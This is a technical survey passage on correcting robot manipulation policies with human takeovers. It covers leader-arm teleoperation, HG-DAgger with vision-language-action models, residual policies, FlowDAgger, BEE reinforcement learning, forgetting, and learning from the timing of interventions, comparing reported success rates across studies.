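The operator of a robot arm usually holds a separate controller, whose position may not match the arm's when the policy makes a mistake. If the controller is 20 centimetres to the left of where it should be, an arm that copies its position exactly will lurch 20 centimetres to the left when the operator takes over.

One solution is to use only the controller's movement after the takeover. The system in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* treats the controller's pose at the moment the operator presses the trigger as equal to the gripper's current pose, so the 20-centimetre offset has no effect. This works with many kinds of arm, but the operator can't feel the robot's position, its joint limits or the forces on it.

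Wu, Shentu and colleagues (2025), in *RoboCopilot*, instead keep the operator's device in the right position all the time. Their robot has two arms on a mobile base, and the operator holds two smaller *leader* arms with roughly the same joints. While the policy runs, motors move the leader arms to match the robot, so the operator can take over at any moment without a jump. During a takeover the roles reverse. If $\theta_L$ and $\theta_F$ are the joint angles of the leader and the robot, the motor torques, leaving out damping, are

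$$\tau_F=K(\theta_L-\theta_F),\qquad \tau_L=\kappa K(\theta_F-\theta_L).$$

The first equation pulls the robot towards the leader. The second pushes back on the operator's hand with a scaled-down force, so the operator can feel when the robot touches something. Wu and colleagues make the leader stiff while it mirrors the robot and softer during teleoperation, when stiffness would tire the operator. They avoid wearable exoskeletons because moving one to match the policy could hurt the wearer.

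A leader arm of this kind fits only robots with similar joints. *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* (Yan, Gongye and colleagues, 2026) instead matches the position and orientation of the leader's and robot's hands. Software calculates where the robot's hand is from its joint angles, then finds leader joint angles that put the leader's hand in the corresponding place. During teleoperation, it runs the same calculation in reverse, from leader to robot. The leader device costs about $1,000.

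Because the two arms differ, the operator can also choose the scale of movement. The robot's hand position $\mathbf x_f$ depends on the leader's position $\mathbf x_l$ through

$$\mathbf x_f=\alpha(\mathbf x_l-\mathbf c_l)+\mathbf c_t,$$

where $\mathbf c_l$ and $\mathbf c_t$ are the centres of the two workspaces. With $\alpha=2$, a 10-centimetre hand movement moves the robot 20 centimetres, which is useful for carrying objects. With $\alpha=0.5$ it moves the robot 5 centimetres. When placing a disk on a pole with a two-millimetre difference in diameter, the smaller scale cut the typical sideways deviation from 6.5 to 2.4 millimetres. The scale stays fixed during a run, because changing it would break the match between the arms.

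Matching the positions at a takeover can still change the force the arm applies. An arm presses on a table because its target position is below the surface. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and a target one centimetre below the surface, it presses with ten newtons. If a takeover resets the target to the arm's actual position, that force disappears immediately, and a part the arm was holding down may shift. The same happens with a mirrored leader, because $\theta_L=\theta_F$ at the switch makes $\tau_F$ zero. Force feedback helps the operator restore the right force, but it can't prevent the initial drop. The small corrections of Xu and colleagues don't involve this switch.

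Returning control to the policy is easier if it has a current plan. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, the policy keeps predicting during the takeover, producing a new action chunk every half second. The headset shows the predicted path, so the operator can check it before releasing the trigger.

### Success with the same number of recordings

Like Yan and colleagues, Wu and colleagues compared takeovers with full demonstrations. Each comparison in the table starts from a policy trained on a small set of demonstrations, then adds either more demonstrations or the same number of recordings with takeovers.

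| Study and task | Initial policy | More demonstrations | Takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, picking metal bars | 38.9% | 66.7% | 77.7% |
| Wu and colleagues, carrying a bar to a distant bin | 33.3% | 58.3% | 91.7% |
| Wu and colleagues, four-step kitchen task | 5% | 0% | 30% |
| Yan and colleagues, sorting cubes | 24% | 40% | 64% |
| Yan and colleagues, placing a disk on a pole | 54% | 60% | 86% |

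Takeovers did better in every comparison, whereas labelled rollouts did not always do so in the study of Berkeley students. The metal-bar picking test used only 18 positions, so the difference there is two trials. In the kitchen task, more demonstrations improved the early steps but not the rate of finishing all four steps. Takeovers let the operator concentrate on the later steps.

The takeovers may not explain all of the improvement. In the carrying task, operators noticed which starting positions made the policy fail and set up more of them. Someone recording ordinary demonstrations could do the same after watching the policy fail. Wu and colleagues also got their best results by retraining from scratch on the collected data, which outperformed continued fine-tuning in most of their tests.

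Their simulation results support using on-policy data more generally but don't test human gating. A trained policy served as the expert, and a program gave it control whenever its action differed enough from the learner's. Such a gate can catch an error that a person watching the robot would miss.

The interface made a large difference for precise work. Yan and colleagues had operators correct the same initial policy with a keyboard, a virtual-reality controller and their leader arm. The retrained policies succeeded in 66%, 74% and 86% of trials on the disk task, respectively, and in 48%, 62% and 64% on the cube task, which needs less precision. Each result came from 50 trials, so the leader-arm policy succeeded in six more trials than the virtual-reality policy on the disk task and only one more on the cube task.

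Yan and colleagues add that an operator often has only one chance to correct a failure, because no one can reliably recreate the failure. At the larger scale, operators placed the disk successfully only about 40% of the time. They also advise correcting the policy's existing way of doing the task, because a policy like theirs can't learn several ways at once.

### Takeovers with vision-language-action models

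Engineers now use much the same procedure with VLAs. *Using HG-DAgger with Franka*, a guide for the RLinf robot-training software, starts with supervised training of π0 or π0.5 on human-guided recordings, then runs the policy on a Franka arm and saves only the expert's steps. *DeMaVLA* has a person decide when to take over as the robot folds clothes, and keeps the same training objective before and after the takeovers.

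In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, HG-DAgger raised the average success rate of X-VLA, a VLA, from 31.6% to 57.8%, using five rollouts with takeovers per condition. The average covers three tasks and three amounts of initial data, and the gains were very uneven. When the task was to put a lemon in a drawer, the initial policy succeeded in at most 4% of runs, although it already completed 1.1 to 1.6 of the task's three stages on average. HG-DAgger raised the success rate on this task to between 56% and 80%. Towel folding improved by at most four percentage points. The comparison had no group with five extra demonstrations, so it can't show whether takeovers were better than more ordinary data.

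*DexHiL* (2026), which trains VLAs for robot hands, compares training on online data with offline training. After three rounds of online data, training that gave takeovers no special treatment reached 80% success at pulling out a tissue, compared with 75% for offline training. At grasping a plush toy, it reached only 20%, compared with 35% offline. A training method that treated takeovers differently reached 95% and 65% on the same tasks, so the benefit of collecting corrections depended on how the training used them.

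The number of useful rounds also depends on the task. In *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), letter-block placement and clothes folding improved quickly with more takeover data and then levelled off, while success at plugging in an Ethernet cable kept rising.

*DeMaVLA* recommends watching the takeover rate to decide when to stop. In *Recova* (2026), average success rose from 23.8% to 77.5% after DAgger fine-tuning. On the task of drawing a mahjong tile, people took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth. Seven episodes are too few to justify stopping on their own, because a policy that still needs help in a quarter of its episodes would get through seven in a row without a takeover about 13% of the time.

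## Fine-tuning a trained robot policy on corrections

In the mug task, a policy may have learned from ten hours of demonstrations, and a round of takeovers may add ten minutes of human control. At ten steps a second, that makes 360,000 demonstrated steps and 6,000 corrected ones. HG-DAgger trains on both together, so only 1.6% of the examples show the policy how to deal with its own mistakes.

To improve a policy with only a few corrections, engineers can give the corrections more weight in training, add a small second policy that adjusts the original policy's actions, choose the normally random input from which the original policy generates its actions, or use the corrections to guide reinforcement learning. The choice affects how much data the robot needs, what it forgets, and whether it can become better than the person who corrects it.

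### Giving corrections more weight

Suppose the policy reaches too far left of a mug's handle, and a human corrects it by 10 millimetres to the right. If the camera image resembles those from 60 demonstrated steps with no sideways movement, the policy minimises squared error by learning the average of all 61 commands, which moves it only 0.16 millimetres to the right. A network can fit both kinds of examples if the images clearly differ, as they do once the mug has tipped over, but many corrections begin when the scene still looks almost normal.

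Weighting changes the balance. Let $D$ be the $N_D$ demonstrated steps, $C$ the $N_C$ corrected steps and $\ell_j(\theta)$ the policy's loss on step $j$. To give corrections a share $q$ of the training, minimize

$$\mathcal L_q(\theta)=(1-q)\,\frac{1}{N_D}\sum_{j\in D}\ell_j(\theta)+q\,\frac{1}{N_C}\sum_{j\in C}\ell_j(\theta).$$

Each corrected step then counts $\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{N_D}{N_C}$ times as much as a demonstrated one. With $q=1/2$ and the numbers above, that factor is 60, and the policy moves 5 millimetres to the right instead of 0.16. Implementations usually leave the losses unweighted and draw half of each training batch from the corrections, which has the same effect on average.

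Intervention-weighted regression (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2020, *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*) weights the training data to balance takeover steps against the rest. Sirius (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2023, *Robot Learning on the Job*) sorts the data into more than two classes. Each step in a class gets the weight $p^*_c/p_c$, where $p_c$ is the class's share of the data and $p^*_c$ is its intended share of the training. Sirius gives takeovers a high weight and reduces the weight of the robot's actions just before a takeover, since those actions probably led to the mistake.

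Xu and colleagues found evidence for treating the steps before and after a human takes over differently. In one test, they sampled steps from a short period after the start of each correction four times as often as other steps, which worked better than sampling all steps equally. Extending the extra sampling to the steps just before the correction lowered the success rate, because it taught the policy more of the behavior that the human was about to correct.

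Weighting corrections more heavily in training can matter as much as collecting them, as the plush-toy test in *DexHiL* showed. But a higher weight adds no information, and ten minutes of corrections may cover only a few dozen separate mistakes. A network trained on each of those correction steps 60 times as often can memorize them without learning when else they apply.

Xu and colleagues compared two extremes, retraining on the plain mixture and fine-tuning on the corrections alone ($q=1$). Their robot had to stand up books that lay flat on a shelf and fit a thin belt around two pulleys. The original book policy, trained on 150 demonstrations, succeeded in 40% of tests, and the original belt policy, trained on 405, succeeded in 15.6%. People then recorded 50 to 100 correction episodes with each of three collection methods.

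Retraining from scratch on all the data produced steady motion but little new behavior. Averaged over the collection methods, success fell by 1.7 percentage points on the book task and rose by 18.8 on the belt task. Fine-tuning on the corrections alone, with the image-processing layers fixed, lowered success by 30 points on the book task and by 15.6 points, to zero, on the belt task. The motions became erratic and soon took the robot into unfamiliar states. Xu and colleagues also tried penalizing departures from the original training data, which made the motion less erratic, but success remained below the other baselines.

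*RaC* (2025) has the operator step in when the robot is about to fail, first driving it back to a state the policy already knows, then demonstrating the next part of the task correctly. This deliberately adds recoveries to the dataset, which ordinary takeovers contain only by accident. Backing the gripper away from a tilted mug and grasping again also demonstrates a recovery that works for many different bad grasps.

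Policies trained on recovery data may also make recovery movements when nothing has gone wrong, as they did in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*. When the training data contains many recoveries, the policy has to learn when one is necessary, and giving those recoveries a high weight makes this harder.

### A small policy on top of a frozen one

A *residual policy* avoids the competition between old and new data by leaving the original policy as it is. The original, or *base*, policy is *frozen*, meaning that training never changes its weights. A second network $r_\phi$ learns only the difference between what the base policy does and what the human wanted, and the robot executes the sum:

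$$a_t=\pi_{\text{base}}(o_t)+r_\phi(o_t,F_t).$$

Compliant Residual DAgger (Xu et al.) also gives the residual policy the measured contact forces $F_t$. If the base policy reaches 10 millimetres too far to the left, the residual policy has to learn only a 10-millimetre correction to the right.

The residual network has about two megabytes of trainable weights and reuses the base policy's image encoder. It runs 50 times a second, so it can react to a slip partway through one of the base policy's action chunks. Each output has 15 numbers. Nine specify a change in the hand's position and orientation, and six specify the force and torque that contact should exert on the hand.

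A low-level controller can later use the force values to press a book against the shelf as hard as the person did, which it couldn't do from the recorded positions alone.

| Training on corrections | Book flipping | Belt assembly |
|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 40% | 15.6% |
| Fine-tuning on corrections alone | 10% | 0% |
| Retraining on all data | 38% | 34% |
| Residual policy with forces | 100% | about 66% |

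The table somewhat favours the residual policy, because the rows for fine-tuning and retraining are averages over the three collection methods, while the last row uses the small corrections that worked best. Each percentage in that row comes from only 20 rollouts for the books and 32 for the belt. The gains were 60 and 50 percentage points, but the abstract by Xu and colleagues gives an improvement of "over 60%" on the two tasks.

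Part of the gain on the belt comes from the new sensor. A base policy trained from the start with force readings succeeded 43.8% of the time, so force sensing without corrections accounts for 28 points. On the book task, a residual policy without force readings got through the second stage in 70% of tests but finished in 35%, slightly below the base policy. The residual policy often failed to press the books firmly enough to leave them standing.

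The form of the corrections mattered too. The residual policy for the books succeeded every time when trained on small pushes, but its success rate was 45 percentage points lower when trained on takeovers, even though operators used the same handle for both. The takeover data led to large, noisy motions, such as pulling the fingers back before a book could stand. A residual policy needs labels that give the difference from the base policy's plan, and a person who has taken over no longer feels that plan.

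A residual policy trained only on corrections can also worsen the robot's behavior at steps where nobody corrected it. Labelling those steps as zero corrections worked best for the book task, where the base policy was fairly reliable. For the belt task, the researchers recorded 15 of the 50 episodes with a person holding the handle throughout, and treated each of those episodes entirely as a correction, even when the person barely pushed.

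Small design choices changed the outcome a lot. Xu and colleagues tested whether the residual network should receive the base policy's planned action as an input:

| | With planned action | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Book flipping | 100% | 75% |
| Belt assembly | 25% | 70% |

The main results use the better option for each task. An engineer with a new task would have to test both, and the reported success rates don't account for choosing the wrong one.

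Updating too often was worse still. In DAgger's theory, frequent updates help because new corrections then match the current policy's mistakes. Xu and colleagues tried this on the book task, starting with 20 episodes and updating after every ten more. The final policy failed every test by inserting the fingers too high, while a policy updated once on 50 episodes succeeded every time. People also had to make larger corrections as the rounds went on. The researchers advise starting to fine-tune on corrections only once the base policy succeeds at least 10% to 20% of the time.

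### Steering a policy through its noise

Adding a correction can push the robot into a movement the base policy would never make. *FlowDAgger* (Murray, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for the correction among movements the base policy can already generate.

Many current policies start with random numbers, called *noise*, and turn them step by step into an action chunk. For the same image of a mug, one set of numbers might lead to a grip on the handle and another to a grip on the rim. If the robot keeps failing when it grips the rim, an engineer can supply noise that leads to the handle grip, without changing the policy.

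Write $x_0=w$ for the noise, $s$ for the observation and $v_\theta$ for the network that says how to change the numbers at each step. The policy repeats

$$x_{k+1}=x_k+\Delta t\,v_\theta(x_k,t_k,s)$$

for $K$ steps, and the result $x_K$ is the action chunk $a$. Here $t_k=k\,\Delta t$ tells the network how far along the process is, $K$ is about ten and $\Delta t=1/K$.

A human correction is an action $a^*$, though, and not a set of noise values. FlowDAgger therefore runs the process backward to find the noise $w^*$ that would have produced the correction. Reversing a step is awkward because the change depends on $x_k$, the very number that the program wants to find. The solution is to start from a rough guess $y_0$, for which the program uses the known number $x_{k+1}$, and to compute each better guess from the last:

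$$y_{m+1}=x_{k+1}-\Delta t\,v_\theta(y_m,t_k,s).$$

In an invented one-dimensional example with $\Delta t=0.1$ and $v_\theta(x)=2x$, a forward step multiplies $x$ by 1.2, so 1 becomes 1.2. Going backward from 1.2, the successive guesses for the original value are 0.96, 1.008, 0.9984 and 1.0003. Stopping at the first guess would leave an error of 4% on each step. Image generators can stop there because they use hundreds of much smaller steps, but a robot policy with ten steps can't. The guesses converge whenever $\Delta t$ times the steepest slope of $v_\theta$ is below 1. Murray and colleagues use five guesses per step, so ten steps need 50 network evaluations for each correction, which is fast enough to do while the person is still working.

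A small *noise policy* $\pi^w$ then learns to predict the right noise $w^*$ from the observation $s$ by minimizing the average of $\lVert\pi^w(s)-w^*\rVert^2$. When the robot runs, it uses $\pi^w(s)$ in place of random noise. Half of each training batch comes from corrections and half from the noise that the policy used in its own successful runs. Intervention-weighted regression uses the same balance, but here the second half trains the noise policy on what to leave unchanged.

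FlowDAgger also works for models that predict future camera images together with the action. Such a model has no separate action-generation process to run backward, so FlowDAgger takes the model's complete prediction, changes only the part that encodes the action, and inverts the whole edited prediction. Murray and colleagues did this with Cosmos-Policy.

FlowDAgger was tested with the vision-language-action model π0.5 on 12 simulated manipulation tasks. Every method had 50 extra rollouts, and each success rate is an average over 75 test runs. FlowDAgger raised average success by 25 percentage points over the frozen base policy and was the best method on eight tasks. On an assembly task, it raised success from 64% to 89%, while a residual policy trained on human corrections lowered it to 53%.

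Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network on 50 new demonstrations beat FlowDAgger at closing a box (70% vs. 59%) and picking objects from a bin (76% vs. 69%). With 75 test runs, differences of a few points could be chance, so FlowDAgger's average gain is better evidence than the number of tasks it won.

The residual policy's failures contrast with its success with the books and the belt. Murray and colleagues suggest that adding a correction works well when the same small offset is enough throughout, as on their door-locking task, where the residual policy did slightly better than FlowDAgger. This is consistent with the results of Xu and colleagues, whose handle limits how far a person can push the arm from its plan. However, their residual policy also had force sensing, so the two sets of results are not fully comparable.

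Murray and colleagues argue that noise keeps the robot within the behavior it learned before. It tends to, but this isn't guaranteed. When the backward guesses converge, every action has some noise that produces it, including actions the base policy would almost never choose. The noise for such an action may be unlike any the base policy was trained on, and a small error by the noise policy could have a large effect.

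Adaptation can run on a consumer graphics card because it doesn't compute gradients for the base policy's weights. It fits within the roughly 8 GB of memory already needed to run π0.5.

### Reinforcement learning with corrections

All three methods so far train the policy to reproduce what the human did, but the study in *Q-OIL* showed that human corrections are often poor. Reinforcement learning can use the same recordings without copying them, because it evaluates each action by the reward that follows.

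*Residual Compliant Policy* (2026) lists reinforcement learning, alongside human corrections and online optimization, as a way to train a residual policy. One reason to try it is to improve precision. *From Imitation to Refinement* (2024) reports that a diffusion policy cloned from a handful of demonstrations succeeded only about half the time at an insertion task.

A robot seldom earns a reward by accident. If it receives one point for plugging in a charger and nothing for coming close, thousands of random movements may all score zero. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, in which a person takes over when the robot is likely to fail, so the data contain successes from early on.

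The learner stores all its experience in one buffer and copies the human's steps into another. Each training batch draws half its examples from each buffer, so the rare human steps again get extra weight. A network called the *critic* learns $Q(s,a)$, the expected total reward after action $a$ in state $s$, and the policy learns to choose actions with a high $Q$. If the human took a clumsy route to the socket and the robot finds a better one, the critic can assign a higher $Q$ to the robot's actions.

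HIL-SERL trains a new policy for each task and does not use a pre-trained VLA. Physical Intelligence's π*0.6 (2025) applies the idea to a VLA. A separate network estimates how well a run is going, and a program uses this estimate to label each action as better or worse than expected. The VLA trains on both kinds of action with their labels, and engineers then prompt it with only the "better" label. Human corrections also get the "better" label. Training updates the VLA's own weights but stays close to supervised learning, which suits very large networks.

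### BEE and the consistency of corrections

*BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) combines reinforcement learning with a frozen VLA. It is based on the observation that human corrections are reliable in some directions and not in others. Someone plugging in a charger must get it level with the socket every time, but can twist their wrist in many ways on the approach. In recordings of one arm, corrections varied about three times as much at the most variable of its seven joints as at the most consistent.

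BEE trains two small networks besides the critic. A *correction model* takes the state and the VLA's proposed action $\tilde a$, and predicts what the human would have done, $\hat a^H$, together with the expected spread $\sigma_i$ in each of the $D$ action numbers. A residual policy then chooses the action $a_\theta$ that the robot executes, by minimizing the average of

$$-Q(s,a_\theta)+\eta\,\lVert a_\theta-\tilde a\rVert^2$$

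subject to

$$\frac1D\sum_{i=1}^{D}\left(\frac{a_{\theta,i}-\hat a^H_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2\le\varepsilon.$$

The first term rewards actions that lead to success, the second keeps the robot near the VLA's proposal, and the constraint keeps it near the predicted correction where people are consistent. Suppose corrections spread by 1 millimetre sideways and by 5 millimetres in height. An action 2 millimetres from the predicted correction in each direction adds 4 to the sum for the sideways difference but only 0.16 for the height difference. The policy must therefore follow the human closely sideways but can search for a better height.

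The constraint's strength also depends on the state, through a learned multiplier that stays near zero where the policy already matches the predicted correction and grows where it doesn't. After training, the robot doesn't need the correction model or the critic.

Zhao and colleagues tested BEE on three tasks with a real two-armed robot and one in simulation. Each real task used 90 episodes, about 20 of corrections recorded in advance and 70 of online training. The simulated task used 20 correction episodes and 25 online ones. The comparison methods had the same total number of episodes. RLT, like BEE, trains a small policy beside the frozen VLA, but it replaces the VLA's proposed action with the human's in its training data. DSRL applies reinforcement learning to the VLA's noise and uses no corrections.

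| Task | VLA alone | DSRL | RLT | BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90.0% | 93.3% | 58.3% | 100.0% |
| Hanging up a snack packet | 0.0% | 13.3% | 21.7% | 85.0% |
| Aligning cloth on a frame | 36.7% | 31.7% | 73.3% | 90.0% |
| Placing a bowl (simulation) | 28.3% | 30.0% | 76.7% | 90.0% |
| Average | 38.8% | 42.1% | 57.5% | 91.2% |

Each figure comes from 60 trials, so the large gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. For the charger and the cloth, however, the test covers only the final, precise phase, not the VLA's approach before it. RLT had no public code, so Zhao and colleagues wrote their own version. That version reached 96.7% on the charger with about three times the online data, which suggests that BEE's main advantage there is that it learns faster.

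The snack packet result is the most striking because the VLA alone never succeeded at that task. Xu and colleagues advise against starting corrections from such a weak policy, but their method learns only from corrections, while BEE can also learn from rewards. Two parts of BEE mattered most on this task. Success dropped sharply when the policy imitated raw corrections, and when the correction model couldn't see the VLA's proposal. Using one limit for the whole action, instead of a separate limit for each number in it, worked just as well on the charger but far less well on the packet.

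Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned the VLA on the operator's corrections, DAgger-style. Success with the charger fell from 90.0% to 63.3%, even though this version had 20 more online episodes than BEE. Together with the drops that Xu and colleagues measured on books and belts, this is fairly strong evidence that naive fine-tuning on a few dozen episodes can damage a working policy. However, VLAs improved with HG-DAgger in several of the projects described earlier, so fine-tuning doesn't always cause damage.

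HIL-SERL scored zero on the snack packet and bowl tasks, and the operator had to control the robot more than 90% of the time. These results are weak evidence of how HIL-SERL performs at its usual scale, because it had to learn a policy from scratch and a few dozen episodes are far too few for tasks that last up to a minute.

BEE needed only modest human control on most tasks. During online training, people controlled 12.2% of the steps on the charger and 17.0% on the snack packet, but 65.3% on the cloth. If training episodes lasted as long as the task itself, 30 to 60 seconds, the online corrections for the packet took 6 to 12 minutes. These figures exclude the 20 episodes recorded in advance and the 200 to 900 demonstrations per task used to initially adapt the VLA.

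### Forgetting

Gao and colleagues list retaining earlier capabilities as one of the challenges of adapting robots. A network stores its skills in shared weights, so changing those weights to improve how a robot grips mugs can also change how it folds shirts. Researchers call a severe loss of earlier skills *catastrophic forgetting*.

| Method | What training changes | Robot data added in the tests | Needs the original demonstrations? | Needs a reward? |
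|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on a mixture | The whole policy | 50–100 correction episodes | Yes | No |
| Residual policy | A small added network | 50–100 correction episodes | No | No |
| FlowDAgger | A small network that chooses noise | 50 rollouts, with corrections where needed | No | No, but it must know which runs succeeded |
| BEE | A small added network, plus two used only in training | 20 correction episodes and 25–70 online ones | No | Yes |

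Training on the old data along with the corrections protects old skills, but only those that the old data include. Companies that release large pre-trained policies often don't release the training data, and retraining on all of it would be expensive anyway. Fine-tuning on the corrections alone avoids both problems but doesn't protect old skills.

If the base policy is frozen, an engineer can reverse any loss in performance by switching off the added network. But the network can still interfere with other tasks while it is on. A residual policy that learned to push down hard on books might also push down on a mug. The zero labels that Xu and colleagues used may not prevent this, because they cover only states from the task they corrected. Switching the network on only for that task avoids the problem if the robot can tell which task it is doing.

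Murray and colleagues report that FlowDAgger preserved pre-trained skills on tasks it had not adapted to. This is a more demanding test than checking that the base weights are unchanged, because it measures what the robot does with the adaptation in place.

BEE's results don't provide comparable evidence, because Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 separately on each task before freezing it. The VLA could have lost general skills during that fine-tuning, before any corrections. The same caution applies to any method that freezes a policy after specializing it.

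### Becoming better than the human

A policy that imitates corrections can outperform the person who made them in some respects. It averages out hand tremor, reacts 50 times a second and doesn't get tired. DAgger's guarantee limits how much worse the learner can be than the expert, but allows it to be better. However, training on corrections doesn't favour a better action over the one the human chose, so a residual policy that learns a detour from the human will keep taking it. FlowDAgger has the same limitation, since its targets are the human's actions translated into noise.

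Reinforcement learning can remove the detour if a shorter path earns more reward. BEE's constraint allows this where corrections vary, but where they are consistent it treats them as correct. If every operator makes the same mistake, the spread is small and the constraint keeps the policy close to that mistake. Zhao and colleagues warn that the predicted spread is also less reliable where corrections are sparse.

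In the experiments, BEE did better than the VLA and policies trained in other ways, and on the charger task it did much better than imitation of the same operator's corrections. The experiments don't establish that the robot surpassed the operator, because they don't compare the policies with the operator's own success rate or speed.

Going beyond imitation also requires a reward. For the charger and snack packet tasks, the operator pressed a button when the task was complete. For the cloth, a vision program compared the cloth's outline with the target area and counted a trial as a success when their overlap exceeded 85% of the total area they covered. Such a reward measures only what its designer included. If the camera checks only where a mug stands, a robot that places it quickly but spills the coffee scores as well as a careful one. A person correcting the robot would have slowed it down.

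## What a correction reveals besides the right action

When a person slows down a robot that is carrying a full mug, the log records the slower commands but not the reason for them. The robot could learn to move slowly with every mug, only with full ones, or only near the edge of the table. The log also doesn't show whether the robot would have spilled the coffee without help, because it has no record of the robot continuing on its own.

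### Three questions about one moment

| Question | Type | Data that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| What does the expert do in states like this one? | Association, $P(a\mid s)$ | Demonstrations |
| What would the expert do if something else had put the robot in this state? | Causal intervention, $P(a\mid do(s))$ | Expert labels on the learner's states |
| What would have happened in this same episode if control had not changed hands? | Counterfactual | None from a physical robot |

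Association and causal intervention can give different probabilities. Suppose half of all mugs are full, and the learner's camera can't show which. The expert carries full mugs slowly and sets them down gently, but handles empty ones quickly. In the demonstrations, every slow-moving mug gets a gentle landing, so $P(\text{gentle}\mid\text{slow})=1$. If the learner moves every mug slowly, an expert who labels these rollouts can see which mugs are full and chooses a gentle landing only for that half, so $P(\text{gentle}\mid do(\text{slow}))=0.5$. Fullness is a *hidden confounder* because it influences both the speed and the landing in the demonstrations, but the learner can't observe it.

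A label on an on-policy state therefore gives some evidence about which features cause the expert's actions, because the learner, not the expert, produced the state. But the learner sets the whole state at once, so the label doesn't show which feature the expert responded to. If a full mug also weighs down the arm and slows the learner, speed and fullness remain linked. With human gating, the expert also intervenes only in states that seem worrying, and a few steps after the takeover, the expert's own actions are producing the states again.

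A takeover doesn't show whether the robot would have failed without it, because a real episode continues in only one way. The person who takes over is predicting what the robot would have done, and may be wrong. A simulator can save the state and run both continuations. On a real robot, an engineer could ask the supervisor to hold back in a random half of the cases that seem to need a takeover. If the robot recovers by itself in 30 of 50 such cases, about 60% of takeovers are unnecessary, but the test doesn't identify which ones. The test would also be expensive if the robot handles wine glasses, since it could break some of them.

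### One correction, four explanations

A gripper closes one centimetre to the left of a mug's handle. The human takes over, opens the gripper, moves it one centimetre to the right and closes it again. The recorded actions are clear, but at least four explanations fit them.

| Explanation | What went wrong | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong position | The policy misjudges where the handle is | The miss stays at about one centimetre at any speed of approach |
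| Wrong timing | The hand was on its way to the handle and closed too early | The miss grows with the speed of approach |
| Wrong object | The policy was reaching for a spoon beside the mug | Moving only the spoon changes where the hand closes |
| Personal preference | The grip would have held, but this person prefers the handle | The robot lifts the mug safely when left alone, and other people don't correct it |

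Corrections at several speeds can separate bad timing from a constant position error, but a single correction can't. If a robot hand moving right at two centimetres a second closes half a second early, it misses by one centimetre. At four centimetres a second, the same timing error makes it miss by two. Ordinary corrections also don't provide a causal intervention on one feature, such as moving the spoon while leaving the mug in place.

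Preference is harder to rule out because doing so requires knowing whether the grip would have held without the correction. In the human study in *Q-OIL*, a reference value function rated the final policy's actions at least as highly as the human's across about 40,000 steps of human control. Both the people and the policy had high success rates, so *Q-OIL* attributes the gap mainly to different valid strategies, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. A supervisor can't see the whole policy, and may correct the robot towards a strategy other than the one it was following.

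Agreement among operators, which BEE relies on, doesn't settle the matter either, since they may all share the same habit.

### Learning from the steps before a takeover

The human's choice of when to take over is also evidence. HG-DAgger ignores it and trains only on the steps the human drove. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) proposed Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), which also uses the steps the robot drove. EIL assumes that the human considers some states and actions good enough, lets the robot continue among them even if the human would have chosen differently, and takes over as soon as the robot leaves them.

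EIL learns a score $c_\theta(s,a)$ for each action, where lower is better, and the policy chooses the action with the lowest score. A threshold $B$ separates good enough from bad. The training loss depends on where a step falls relative to the takeover:

$$\ell(s,a)=\begin{cases}\max\big(0,\;c_\theta(s,a)-B\big) & \text{learner's step, well before a takeover}\\[2pt] \max\big(0,\;B-c_\theta(s,a)\big) & \text{learner's step, just before a takeover}\\[2pt] \lambda\sum_{a'}\max\big(0,\;c_\theta(s,a)-c_\theta(s,a')\big) & \text{human's step}\end{cases}$$

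The top line penalizes a high score for an action that nobody interrupted. The middle line penalizes a low score for an action that led to a takeover. The bottom line is the imitation term, weighted by $\lambda$, which penalizes any alternative $a'$ that scores better than the human's action. As written, all three losses are zero if every action scores exactly $B$, so an implementation has to exclude that solution, for example by requiring a margin.

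In the experiments on a small car, "just before" meant the last 15 steps before the human took over. The car planned 15 steps ahead, so it had usually been heading for the bad state for about that long. In the mug rollout, the gripper starts to drift at step 200 and the human takes over at step 211. The same rule would mark steps 196 to 210 as bad, including four harmless ones. If the human waited until step 231, it would mark steps 216 to 230 as bad and treat the first 16 steps of drifting as acceptable.

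EIL has a guarantee like DAgger's because every learner step gets some label. Spencer and colleagues treat each takeover as the end of the learner's episode, and their no-regret argument bounds the average loss on the states the learner visits. The argument holds even if the human only presses a stop button and never demonstrates anything. It doesn't extend to HG-DAgger, which leaves the learner's own steps unlabelled. However, EIL's guarantee only covers loss measured against its labels, and the accuracy of those labels depends on the assumption about when people take over.

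Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, a longer account of the method, report these results for a real car at one-tenth scale that learned to turn a sharp corner under a human supervisor:

| Method | Human steps until no collisions | Total steps | Jerkiness of final steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | Never within 1,680 | 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
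| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 |

HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions sooner than EIL and with less human driving, but its car weaved, probably because most of its data were abrupt recoveries. EIL's data also included smooth stretches where nobody had intervened. On this corner, EIL's extra labels made the car drive better but didn't make it learn faster. In simulation, where a program decided when to take over, EIL outperformed the other methods for the same number of both expert steps and total steps.

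### Takeovers as a reward

EIL needs someone to choose how many steps before a takeover to blame. *RLIF* uses reinforcement learning to work this out. The step just before a takeover earns a reward of −1, and every other step earns 0. This reward alone trains the robot to avoid future takeovers. If each step of delay shrinks a reward by 1%, a takeover at step 211 makes the action at step 200 worth about −0.90. Actions that also appear in many runs without a takeover get a better average, so with more runs the blame can gradually shift to the actions that cause takeovers.

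RLIF doesn't have to copy the human's actions, so they can be poor. Someone who slams on the brakes just before a crash drives badly but correctly marks a situation to avoid. RLIF does assume that the human is more likely to take over after the learner acts badly. In the simulations, a program took over with 95% probability when a reference value function assigned the expert's action a sufficiently higher value than the learner's, and with 5% probability otherwise. A comparison version took over at random moments.

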